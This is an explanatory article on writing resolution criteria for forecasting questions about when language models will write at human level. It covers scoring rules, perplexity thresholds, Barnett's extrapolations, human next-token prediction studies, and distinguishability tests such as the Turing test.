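# Designing resolution criteria for forecasts of when language models reach human-level written performance

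## What a forecasting question is, and why "human-level writing" is hard to put into one

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability, a number or a date, and that somebody later checks against what happened. Since at least 2020, forecasters on public websites have used such questions to estimate when language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will write as well as people do. Every question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding its outcome. These rules can be short for an election or a rocket launch, but they are harder to set for writing because no instrument measures how good a text is. The question writer has to use something checkable instead, such as a test score, an exam grade or the verdict of a panel of readers. This substitution is called an operationalisation, and the measurable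 result it relies on is called the question's anchor.

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a whole word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. In an example from the essay *Forecasting progress in language models*, the most likely next word after "The dog ate my" is "homework". A model's context length is the number of tokens it can take in at once, which limits how long a document it can read or continue without losing access to the beginning.

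Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model can score well on benchmarks without writing well. In Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #1* market, eleven traders bet on how much time would pass between a model matching human experts on every major language benchmark of the time and an AI reaching human-level language skills. Their combined estimate was 4.3 years.

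### The parts of a question

According to the *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, a question has a title, a background section that gives context, and resolution criteria, which normally decide the outcome on their own. The question's writer can move tedious detail into fine print. The writer should also name a resolution source, meaning the page, paper, body or person whose report settles the question, and a fallback in case that source disappears. Each question has an opening date, a closing date after which nobody can change a forecast, and a resolution date, which is often only a guess at when the answer will be known.

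Manifold, a site where anyone can set up a market on a question, hosted one called *Will AI convincingly mimic Scott Alexander's writing in style, depth, and insight before 2026?* Alexander is a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, and the question's background section briefly describes him. The criteria require an AI-written post of more than 3,000 words, on one of his usual topics and in his style, and a test of that post on at least 30 readers who know his work. A successful test can be reported in any "credible blog post or document", but without such a report by 1 January 2026, the answer is no. The market's creator kept the right to judge whether a test was fair.

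A forecasting question can end with yes, no, a number or a date, or it can end without an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the rules do not fit them. Forecasters receive no score in either case. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the site's historical annulment rate at about 8%.

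### Three forms

Questions about machine writing usually take one of three forms: "will it happen by date X", "when will it happen" and "what will the score be on date X".

Metaculus has asked about nearly the same event in both the "by date" and "when" forms. Forecasters give a single probability on *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times ...* (2020), which concerns the newspaper's bestseller list and has a deadline of 1 January 2030. On *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times ...* (2022), they spread their probability over a range of dates. At one point the site showed 52% for the "before 2030" question and a median date of 25 October 2029 for the "when" question. These figures agree, because a median in late October 2029 puts slightly more than half the probability before 1 January 2030. The "when" form provides more information, because a reader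 can find the probability for any deadline and see how uncertain forecasters are about the date, which a single probability doesn't show. At another reading, when the median was March 2029, the spread was wide, with the middle half of the probability between November 2026 and March 2034, and 2.4% after 2099.

In the "what score" form, forecasters predict only a measurement, not an event. An example is Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), which uses Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. It resolves according to the online dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, as it stands at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time that day. A company's announced score for its own model counts only if the dashboard shows it by then. Forecasters divide their probability among seven score bands. An early crowd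 forecast put 45% probability on a score from 55% up to 65%, and none on 75% or more.

With this form, nobody has to decide in advance which score equals human level, and the forecasts are easy to grade. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts for five benchmarks with the actual results and found the median forecast mostly close. Loosely worded milestones are much harder to grade. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a list that included translating "as well as a fluent but non-expert human" and called dating each achievement "hard and subjective". Numeric questions can still go unresolved, however. Metaculus annulled *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model on the Penn Treebank* (2021), a question on how well models predict the words of a standard collection of text.

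### Crowd forecasts, market prices and scores

Metaculus asks each forecaster for a probability and combines the answers into a community prediction, which is the median forecast with more weight on recent ones. Manifold and Polymarket are markets where users buy shares in an outcome, and the price of a share serves as a probability. In an example from Manifold's *FAQ*, a "yes" share costs $0.50 and pays $1 if the answer is yes, so a trader who believes the chance is 60% expects to gain $0.10 per share. Such purchases push the price up until nobody expects to profit by buying more. Manifold uses play money, while a winning share on Polymarket pays one US dollar.

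A market price therefore gives more weight to people who bet more, and one person can move the price a long way in a market with little money. A median is hard for any one forecaster to shift. A trader who agrees with the current price has nothing to gain from trading, whereas a Metaculus forecaster who agrees with the crowd still earns a score for being right.

The simplest such score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% earns (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is no. A forecast of 50% always earns 0.25. (Some platforms add up the squared errors for yes and for no, which doubles every figure.)

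Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. Its baseline version for yes-or-no questions is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, and a forecast of 50% earns zero. Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The table shows this for someone who believes the chance of yes is 80%. The baseline points for each outcome come from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

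| Forecast given | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Brier on average | Baseline if yes | Baseline if no | Baseline on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | +85 | −232 | +22 |

Metaculus also averages scores over the life of a question. A "by date" question can end early only with a yes, so forecasters could raise their average scores by starting with inflated forecasts. To prevent this, Metaculus enters a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date.

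A Brier score means little unless you know the questions behind it. Bosse and colleagues tested late-2025 models on 1,499 questions, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149. Only about 29% of those questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.21, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A single question shows even less, since a yes is consistent with both a 60% forecast and a 70% forecast.

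### What "as well as a professional" leaves open

Consider the sentence "a model writes a report as well as a professional". Bosse and colleagues use the term "proto-question" for a question of this sort, whose general thrust is clear but whose wording is too loose to settle. One loose word is enough. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a company that sells AI forecasting, uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, each months apart. The sentence about the report has many more gaps:

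- What is measured: the quality of the text, its likeness to human text, or its success in the world?
- Which report? A two-page summary and a market study that takes six weeks are both reports.
- Which professional? It could be a trainee, an average practitioner or the best in the field, with an afternoon or a month to do the work.
- Who judges, and does the judge know which text came from the model?
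- How many attempts does the model get, and may a person choose the best draft or edit it?
- Who runs the test, and what is the answer if nobody does?

Suppose a model writes ten versions of a report, and readers compare them with an analyst's report without knowing which is which. They prefer the model's first version to the analyst's 35% of the time and its best version 60% of the time. If "as well as" means winning at least half of the comparisons, the answer is yes when the model is allowed ten attempts and no when it is allowed one. Both readings are reasonable, because a professional hands in one report, but a customer who can have ten drafts in a few minutes will pick the best.

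Traders notice such gaps when they have something at stake. On Manifold's *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, one trader asked what kind of philosophy degree the judges would need. Another objected that whoever picked the human-written entries for comparison could favour the AI by choosing dull ones.

A forecast can depend heavily on whether anyone will run the test. Traders at one time gave the Scott Alexander question a 10% chance. They gave 81% to Manifold's *Will an AI generate a blog post indistinguishable from Robin Hanson's writing*, which has the same deadline and similar wording but is conditional on someone conducting a test. The gap may have other causes, since Hanson is a different blogger and his market had 25 traders, compared with 334 for Alexander's. But if Alexander's question also had an 81% chance given a test, the 10% would imply only about a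 12% chance that anyone would run one and publish it in time. On that reading, the 10% is mostly a forecast of whether anyone will organise an experiment.

Long criteria do not always remove ambiguity. One of the three tests in the Alexander question shows readers pairs of posts, one genuine and one by an AI. The AI passes if at least 60% of readers "cannot correctly identify" its post "in at least 30% of the pairs". This could mean that those readers must get at least 30% of the pairs wrong, or that they must get fewer than 30% right. Readers who see no difference and guess will be right about half the time, so the AI would pass under the first reading and fail under the second. The first is surely the intended reading, since the second would require readers to do worse than chance.

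Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows the written text wherever it can, because two careful readers should be forecasting the same thing. But a clear rule can resolve a question in a way its author didn't intend. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question misaligned when its letter departs from its spirit. A substitute measure does little harm if it closely tracks what people care about, as press reports of an election result usually do.

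It is often hard to find a question about writing that measures what people care about and can also be checked. The *Long list of AI questions* includes questions that meet only one of these requirements. One is the year in which a company releases a model with a context length of a million words. Anyone could look that up, but the date doesn't measure how well the model writes. Another is the year of the first "high quality" scientific textbook by an AI. This is much closer to what people care about, but nobody could settle it without first deciding what "high quality" means. It fails what Metaculus, after the psychologist Philip Tetlock, calls the clairvoyance test, because even a person who could see the future perfectly couldn't answer it.

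A question can also pass that test without measuring what it was meant to measure. Manifold's *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI make the NYT ...* would resolve yes if a book "making a serious claim to be written by an AI" appeared on the newspaper's bestseller list by the end of 2025. One trader pointed out that a book with a human name on the spine would seem to count as a no, even if a model had written all of the text. The market resolved no on 1 January 2026, but the 2025 bestsellers could still have contained any amount of unacknowledged machine writing.

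## Scores for predicting text as the threshold

Researchers can measure exactly how well a language model predicts the next word of a text. In 2021 Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions for Metaculus, proposed using that measurement to estimate when human-level language models would arrive. His essay *Forecasting progress in language models* sets the threshold at the entropy of English, a measure of how unpredictable English text is. A model that reached it would predict text as well as possible. This kind of threshold is attractive to question writers because it is a single number and no panel of readers has to agree on it, but it measures prediction, which is a different skill from writing.

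### Entropy, cross-entropy and perplexity

The surprise of an outcome x with probability p(x) is −log₂ p(x), measured in bits. Unlikely outcomes carry more surprise. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Barnett explains this with coins. Each toss of a fair coin carries 1 bit of surprise, so its entropy is 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is easier to predict. Heads carries about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.32 bits, so its entropy, the average surprise, is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits. English is also partly predictable, since a "u" nearly always follows a "q", but nobody can deduce a whole poem from its first word.

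A language model doesn't know the true probabilities p and has to use its own estimates, m. Its average surprise is called the cross-entropy:

H(p, m) = −Σ p(x) log₂ m(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖m)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise from the model's errors. It is never negative, and it is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Someone who believes the 90% coin is fair has an average surprise of 1 bit per toss, of which 0.47 bits come from the coin and 0.53 from the mistake.

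Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale:

PP(m) = 2^H(p, m)

A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. For the 90% coin, the lowest possible perplexity is 2^0.47 ≈ 1.4, and the person who believes the coin is fair has a perplexity of 2. To measure a model's perplexity, researchers run it over a text, record the probability it gave each word that actually came next, and average the surprises.

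### From Shannon's estimates to a number for English

Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in the early 1950s. He defined it as the value that F_N = K_N − K_(N−1) approaches as N grows, where K_N is the entropy of blocks of N symbols. F_N is the average surprise of a symbol given the N − 1 symbols before it. Counting blocks in a large body of text gives F_N for small N, but this fails for larger N because almost every long block is unique. Shannon also had people predict text from 100 characters of context.

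Shannon estimated that the entropy of English lies between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. He warned of "considerable sampling error" and noted that the lower bound holds only for an ideal predictor, whereas his data came from people. The writer Gwern Branwen, whose collection of later estimates Barnett quotes, put the true value at around 0.8.

Researchers usually report perplexity per word, so Barnett converted these figures. Words in the Penn Treebank average 5.6 characters. Shannon's lower bound therefore gives 0.6 × 5.6 = 3.36 bits per word, or a perplexity of 2^3.36 ≈ 10. His upper bound gives 7.28 bits per word, or a perplexity of about 155. The table also includes the score of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and the perplexity of 12 that Shen and colleagues proposed as human level in 2017.

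| Figure | Bits per character | Bits per word | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's lower bound | 0.60 | 3.36 | 10 |
| Human level according to Shen and colleagues | 0.64 | 3.58 | 12 |
| GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank | 0.78 | 4.36 | 20.5 |
| Branwen's estimate | 0.80 | 4.48 | 22 |
| Shannon's upper bound | 1.30 | 7.28 | 155 |

Shannon's bounds differ by a factor of about two in bits but by a factor of 15 in perplexity, because perplexity grows exponentially with bits. It also grows exponentially with the assumed word length. With 5.1 characters per word, which Barnett gives as a rough average for English, the perplexity range would be 8 to 99.

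GPT-3 had already done much better than the upper bound. Barnett didn't find this surprising, since people can understand English well without being good at guessing the next character. He used the lower bound as his main threshold. But GPT-3's score is slightly better than the perplexity of 22 that follows from Branwen's estimate, and no model can predict text better than the text's true entropy allows. So 0.8 bits can't be right for the Penn Treebank at this word length, unless GPT-3 had seen some of the test text in training. Each collection of text has its own entropy, so an estimate for English in general may be too high or too low for a particular collection.

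### The extrapolation

Barnett took his data from Papers With Code, a website that listed the best published results on each benchmark. He kept the benchmarks with at least five record-setting papers and at least one result from 2020 or later, which left eight. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's records, measured in bits, and calculated when the line would reach 0.6 bits per character.

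He did this in two ways. The first method uses one data point for each new record, placed at its publication date. The second uses one point every 14 days, set to the record at that time, so a record that lasts for years counts more.

| Benchmark | Date by first method | Date by second method |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | November 2021 | September 2022 |
| Text8 | March 2022 | March 2025 |
| WikiText-2 | June 2022 | October 2024 |
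| enwiki8 | June 2022 | February 2023 |
| Hutter Prize | June 2022 | March 2025 |
| Penn Treebank, by word | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| One Billion Word | January 2029 | April 2027 |
| Penn Treebank, by character | November 2034 | April 2035 |

The first method gives a mean date of 23 December 2024 and a median of 18 June 2022. The two differ so much because of the character version of the Penn Treebank, without which the mean would be in July 2023. The second method gives a mean in January 2026 and a median in late December 2024. The table's dates for the word and character versions of the Penn Treebank are about ten years apart, which is hard to explain if both lines measure the distance to the same human level.

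Barnett also tried thresholds of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 bits, which moved each date by a few years at most. He acknowledged that he hadn't estimated the entropy of each benchmark's text, that the data came from users' submissions, and that he had "blindly used linear regression". Many of the recent records came from models with extra training data, which he thought could reasonably count as cheating. He said the result was not his considered view and that he might have made mistakes. He concluded that either the trends would soon break down or human-level models would probably arrive within a decade or two.

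Both lines for WikiText-103 reach the threshold by September 2022, but the best perplexity in February 2023 was 14.8, according to a 2021 Metaculus question about that benchmark. That is about 0.69 bits per character, at 5.6 characters per word. This is only a rough check on the projected date because Metaculus excluded models with extra training data and Barnett did not.

### The Metaculus question

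Barnett offered several Metaculus questions to test his model. *When will a language model be developed that, when tested, yields approximately human-level output?* (2021) opened on 24 September 2021 and is due to close on 1 January 2100. Its 36 forecasters gave a median date of 5 June 2024, with the middle half of their probability between May 2023 and February 2027. They put 0.6% on dates after 2099.

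In November 2025 the question was still unresolved, but more than half of the crowd's probability was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have stopped updating their answers, and others may have believed that a human-level model already existed and the question only had to be resolved. The median doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it can't be read as a current estimate of when models will reach human level.

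The word "output" in the question's title also suggests text that a model writes, while the threshold in Barnett's essay concerns text that a model predicts. In the annulled companion question from the same day, Barnett's *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* (2021), 18 forecasters expected the best score on the Penn Treebank at the end of 2024 to be 19.9, barely better than GPT-3's 20.5 and far from 10 or 12. Yet forecasters on the main question expected approximately human-level output about six months before then. The two groups were small and may have had few members in common, but their forecasts are consistent only if most people on the main question had in mind something other than a perplexity of 10 or 12 on the Penn Treebank.

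### Where the human figure of 12 came from

Shen and colleagues estimated a human-level perplexity of about 12 by extrapolating from people's ratings of sentences, not by measuring how well people predict words. People rated sentences from 0, "clearly inhuman", to 3, "clearly human". For each source of sentences, Shen and colleagues divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s. They then fitted a curve relating this ratio to perplexity for the language models they had, and extended it to the ratio for human sentences to get the figure of 12. From the pace of progress at the time, they concluded that models needed another 10 to 20 years, which meant 2027 to 2037.

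Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, reject the figure. Shen and colleagues' best model was a small network of an older type, far from human quality, so there was no data for most of the curve between the models and the human point. The curve was also a cubic polynomial, which can bend sharply outside the range of the data. Finally, people rated single sentences, so a model could earn a perfect ratio and still be unable to write two paragraphs that fit together.

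In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro compared the human score of 12 with GPT-3's 20.5, and many people repeated the comparison. The two scores also come from different datasets, the 12 from the One Billion Word benchmark and the 20.5 from the Penn Treebank. Shlegeris and colleagues consider this the smaller problem, because GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had fairly similar scores on both.

A question that used "a perplexity of 12" would need to specify a unit as well as a dataset. In the same paper, GPT-J-6B, a freely available model from 2021, has a perplexity of 12.5 per token on a large mixed collection of text. If the text has 1.3 tokens per word, that equals 12.5^1.3 ≈ 27 per word. Misreading the 12.5 as a per-word figure would put the model almost exactly at human level. A commenter on *Forecasting progress in language models* made the related objection that perplexity depends on the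 model's vocabulary and on how researchers prepare the text.

### How well people predict text

Shlegeris and colleagues ran two experiments to compare people and models on text from the web. In the first, 60 people played an online game for $30 an hour. They guessed each next token in a passage and saw the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same material. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, did better than every player.

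Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap may exist because people are not used to guessing tokens instead of words. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, about 62% of the total, the gap became considerably smaller. People did about as well in an earlier study by Goldstein and colleagues, which used a podcast transcript. The pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

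Accuracy only shows whether the top guess is right, while perplexity depends on the probability given to the right token. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so the second experiment estimated them indirectly. Its 54 participants read the beginning of a text and saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by a small version of GPT-2. They chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. These answers show how likely people find each alternative x compared with the real token y. If r(x, y) is that ratio, then the probability people give to the real token is

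h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all tokens, including y itself. Suppose there are only three tokens, and people consider one wrong token twice as likely as the right one and the other equally likely. The right token then has a probability of 1 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 25%. The researchers couldn't ask about every alternative, so they used a sample from GPT-2 and weighted the answers to correct for the way they had drawn it.

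People did worse than small models on this measure too, but the evidence is weaker than in the first experiment. It rests on only 120 predictions and on the assumption that everyone has the same probabilities in mind. The scoring also penalizes people who are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage, and some players found it hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues say they have reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, but no good way to measure it precisely.

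*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews studies that compare models' predictions with the time people take to read each word. People read predictable words faster, so a model that predicts as people do should assign lower probabilities to the words that slow readers down. At first, models that were better at predicting text also matched reading times better, but from about 2022 the relationship reversed because the text was much more predictable to the newer models than to readers.

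Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. A child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3's training data contained as many as 15 trillion. Such a model can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers can't. It can also recall any name that appeared thousands of words earlier. Both abilities reduce perplexity, but a writer doesn't need them to produce ordinary reports.

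These results produce very different answers to the question of when models reach human level at prediction:

- If human level means doing as well as real people at guessing the next token, models had reached it before the Metaculus question opened in September 2021. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-Neo from March 2021.
- If it means a perplexity of 12 on the One Billion Word benchmark, models were still far away in February 2023. The best score without extra training data was then 20.25, close to the 21 that forecasters had expected in Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on One Billion Word be* (2021).
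- If it means matching the entropy of English exactly, a model would have to make no errors at all in its probabilities, and that may never happen.

### Why good prediction is not good writing

People predicted text worse than GPT-2 but wrote much more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer has to find only one reasonable continuation, whereas a model gets a low perplexity by giving the right probability to every plausible one. To do that, the model has to learn many features of text that don't affect whether a reader finds it coherent.

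Perplexity is also an average over all words, and most words depend mainly on the few before them. A commenter on Barnett's essay argued that models would learn these local patterns before large-scale ones. Large-scale patterns can have little effect on the score. Suppose that ten words in a 5,000-word report depend on following the argument from beginning to end, and that a model that follows it saves 5 bits on each. The total saving is 50 bits, or 0.01 bits per word, which would lower a perplexity of 20.5 to about 20.4. A model that only became slightly better at commas and stock phrases, saving 0.1 bits on every word, would lower it to 19.1 and so get the better score, even though the first model would write the better report.

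Even perfect prediction wouldn't guarantee good writing, because most human text is not written by experts. Barnett gives the example of a text that begins "The following is a proof that P = NP", a famous problem in computer science. A model that predicts what people write should continue with something like a crank's proof or a hoax, since those usually follow such an opening. A model at the entropy of English would reproduce the whole range of human writing, bad and good, so a question about professional reports needs a higher standard.

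### What Barnett defended and what he withdrew

Barnett's main argument for perplexity was that it is hard to game. A company can train a model for a particular exam and raise its score without making it more capable in general. He argued that nobody can do this with perplexity, except by cheating in ways that are easy to detect, because a model that predicts English extremely well must have learned a great deal about English. As evidence that perplexity tracks quality, he cited a Google study in which it correlated strongly with people's ratings of how sensible and specific a chatbot's replies were.

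This is a good reason to use perplexity for ranking similar models. But it doesn't show where human level falls on the scale, because a person writes far better than a model with the same perplexity. The claim about gaming also depends on the rules. Extra training data can lower the score, as Barnett acknowledged, and a model may have been trained on the test text. The criteria would have to specify which data a model may use and who checks.

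Barnett later changed his mind about the threshold, though he kept the idea of forecasting from models' prediction scores. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he wrote that his earlier approach "too easily hand-waved away some important details". He had seen the problem in a formula by Hoffmann and colleagues from 2022, which describes how cross-entropy falls as models grow:

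L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The two fractions shrink as N and D increase but never reach zero, so the total approaches E without reaching it. E corresponds to the entropy of the text, which Barnett had called the human level. Taken literally, the formula implies that a model needs infinite computing power to write like a person. The straight lines of 2021 did not show this, because a falling straight line crosses E and continues to levels that no model can reach.

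To solve this, Barnett put human level slightly above E. How far above depends on how much text a judge would need to read before noticing that a model wrote it, which is the basis of the method he called the Direct Approach.

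## Text that a judge cannot tell from a person's

A judge who reads enough of a model's text will eventually notice that no person wrote it, unless the model imitates people perfectly. Better imitation takes longer to detect, so a question writer can choose a length of text and count a model as human-level when judges can't identify it within that length. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) shows how to estimate this length from a model's prediction score, which is the central step of the Direct Approach. The Turing test is a version of this idea for typed conversation, and forecasters have used it for several questions and a $20,000 bet.

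### How much text an ideal judge needs

The calculation starts from a model's excess loss, also called its Kullback–Leibler divergence from human text. This is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token has a perplexity only 1% above the lowest possible value.

Suppose a judge knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token. The judge starts with even odds on who wrote a text. If the first token is twice as likely to come from a person as from the model, the odds double in favour of a person, and the judge continues like this through the text. In logarithms, the evidence adds up:

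log(odds after reading) = log(odds before) + Σ log(p(x) / m(x))

If a person wrote the text, each token adds evidence for a person that on average equals the excess loss. If the model wrote it, evidence for the model builds up at nearly the same rate, as long as the excess loss is small.

The judge stops on reaching 90% confidence, which means odds of 9 to 1, or a total of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 nats. Such a judge is right nine times out of ten, so the average total at the end is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 ≈ 1.76 nats in the right direction. At 0.01 nats per token, this takes about 176 tokens, or some 135 words. For a confidence level γ, the expected number of tokens is

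E[K] ≈ (2γ − 1) × ln(γ / (1 − γ)) / KL

A judge who wants to be 99% sure needs about 450 tokens instead of 176, so criteria that use this idea have to state a confidence level.

### From an ideal judge to a human one

People miss most of the evidence that an ideal judge would use. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor S, which divides the evidence from each token:

log(odds after reading) = log(odds before) + (1/S) × Σ log(p(x) / m(x))

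A judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as much text as a perfect judge. On average, this is the same as noticing only 2% of the evidence and using it perfectly. In the example, the 176 tokens become about 8,800, or roughly 6,800 words, which is within the 3,000 to 10,000 words that Barnett gives as the length of a research paper.

Barnett and Besiroglu call the resulting number k-performance. It is the average amount of output a particular judge needs to reliably tell a model from a human expert at the same task. In their example, a chess program has a k-performance of 250 moves relative to a grandmaster. Most games end long before move 250, so a grandmaster could rarely recognise the program from a single game. The program should therefore play at least about as well as a grandmaster.

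The table shows the expected number of tokens at 90% confidence.

| Excess loss per token | Ideal judge | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 50 | Slowdown of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 18 | 176 | 880 | 4,400 |
| 0.01 nats | 176 | 1,760 | 8,800 | 44,000 |
| 0.001 nats | 1,760 | 17,600 | 88,000 | 440,000 |

Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurement of the slowdown factor, so they averaged estimates from members of Epoch's team. These gave a 70% chance that it lies between about 10 and 289. Over that range, a model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats would stay undetected for between 1,700 tokens (a long blog post) and 51,000 tokens (a short book). They were also unsure how long the undetected text would have to be before AI could transform the economy, and gave a range of about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens.

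This uncertainty about the slowdown greatly affects any forecast of dates. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for their formula (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), staying undetected for ten times as long takes about three million times as much computing power in training. If the slowdown is 10 instead of 289, training takes a few billion times as much computing power.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90% sure whether a person wrote it. They would earn rewards for speed and for being right about as often as they claimed. An experiment like this could settle a forecasting question without anyone needing to know the entropy of English. The criteria would specify the kind of text, the judges, the confidence level and a number of words.

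### Whether undetectable text is competent text

The method assumes that a model is at least as good as people at a task if no judge can tell its work from theirs, because a worse model's mistakes would reveal it. A model can also be good at a task without resembling people, as when a program plays Go extremely well but in a way that no person would. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore present their result as an upper limit on the computing power that a model needs. A model could become as useful as an expert much earlier, without imitating one.

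How much we can conclude from the premise depends on the judge. An ideal judge would notice if a model's market studies contained slightly more false figures than an analyst's. A reader who doesn't check figures wouldn't, and a slowdown factor of 50 allows for many such oversights. Stronger judges would catch the false figures, but they would also notice differences unrelated to quality, such as how often the model uses semicolons.

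One reader of Barnett's proposal doubted that the constant E in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula measures the entropy of English. The reader argued that E is only the limit for one kind of model trained on one kind of data, and that another design could have a different limit. Barnett agreed but answered that E should match the entropy for a sufficiently flexible model. He conceded that limited context length would probably keep real models from reaching that entropy. He also had no data on how the loss falls for scientific papers rather than general web text.

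The same reader asked why a low loss should indicate human-level reasoning when people predict tokens worse than GPT models do. Barnett replied that his method depends only on how well people can tell a model's text from a person's, not on how well they predict text. This answer removes the main problem with a fixed perplexity threshold.

Another objection was that important papers contain new ideas, but a model that matches existing papers might only rehash them. His reply to this was weaker. He said GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, and that he wanted to estimate when models could think reliably over long texts. He accepted that science also requires observing the world.

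Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant but disliked the constant slowdown factor, because judges who knew they were slow could correct for it by drawing stronger conclusions from the same evidence. He thought people probably also mistake evidence for one side as evidence for the other. He added that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally produce an unmistakable giveaway. If this happens in one report out of 20, and judges who see each report next to a person's can only guess about the other 19, they will identify the model 52.5% of the time. That is close to chance, even though a client who orders 20 reports will get one bad one on average.

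A later study, *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the slowdown factor isn't constant. The researchers collected answers to questions about short stories from people and from two GPT models, then showed judges one human and one AI answer at a time. A simple statistical classifier, using features such as length, typos and punctuation, separated the human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5's answers were therefore still clearly different from the human ones, but human judges found the difference much harder to see than with GPT-4. Their sensitivity, which is zero for guessing, fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when they had to pick the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick the person's. GPT-5 scored above 2 on both tasks when it acted as the judge.

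The classifier had an advantage over the human judges because it had learned from labelled examples. Picking the AI's answer from a pair is logically the same as picking the person's, but the human judges did much better at one than at the other, so resolution criteria should specify the exact question that judges have to answer.

### Two-hour conversations

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine that both try to appear human. Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, left most of the details open, so anyone who bases a bet or a forecasting question on it has to write the rules. He mentioned five minutes of questioning and a figure of 70%, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these are part of a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not the criterion for passing.

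In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published the rules:

- Three judges each interview the computer and three people, known as foils, for two hours apiece. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews.
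- The judges must not know the foils, and all four candidates may invent their life stories.
- Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the foils.
- A committee chooses the judges and foils and writes the detailed procedures. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their delegates, have one seat each and together choose a neutral third member.

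A session has at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. The number matters because rankings from three judges are noisy. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would pass the ranking part of a trial 56% of the time. Over three trials, it would have a 92% chance of passing that part at least once and an 18% chance of passing it every time.

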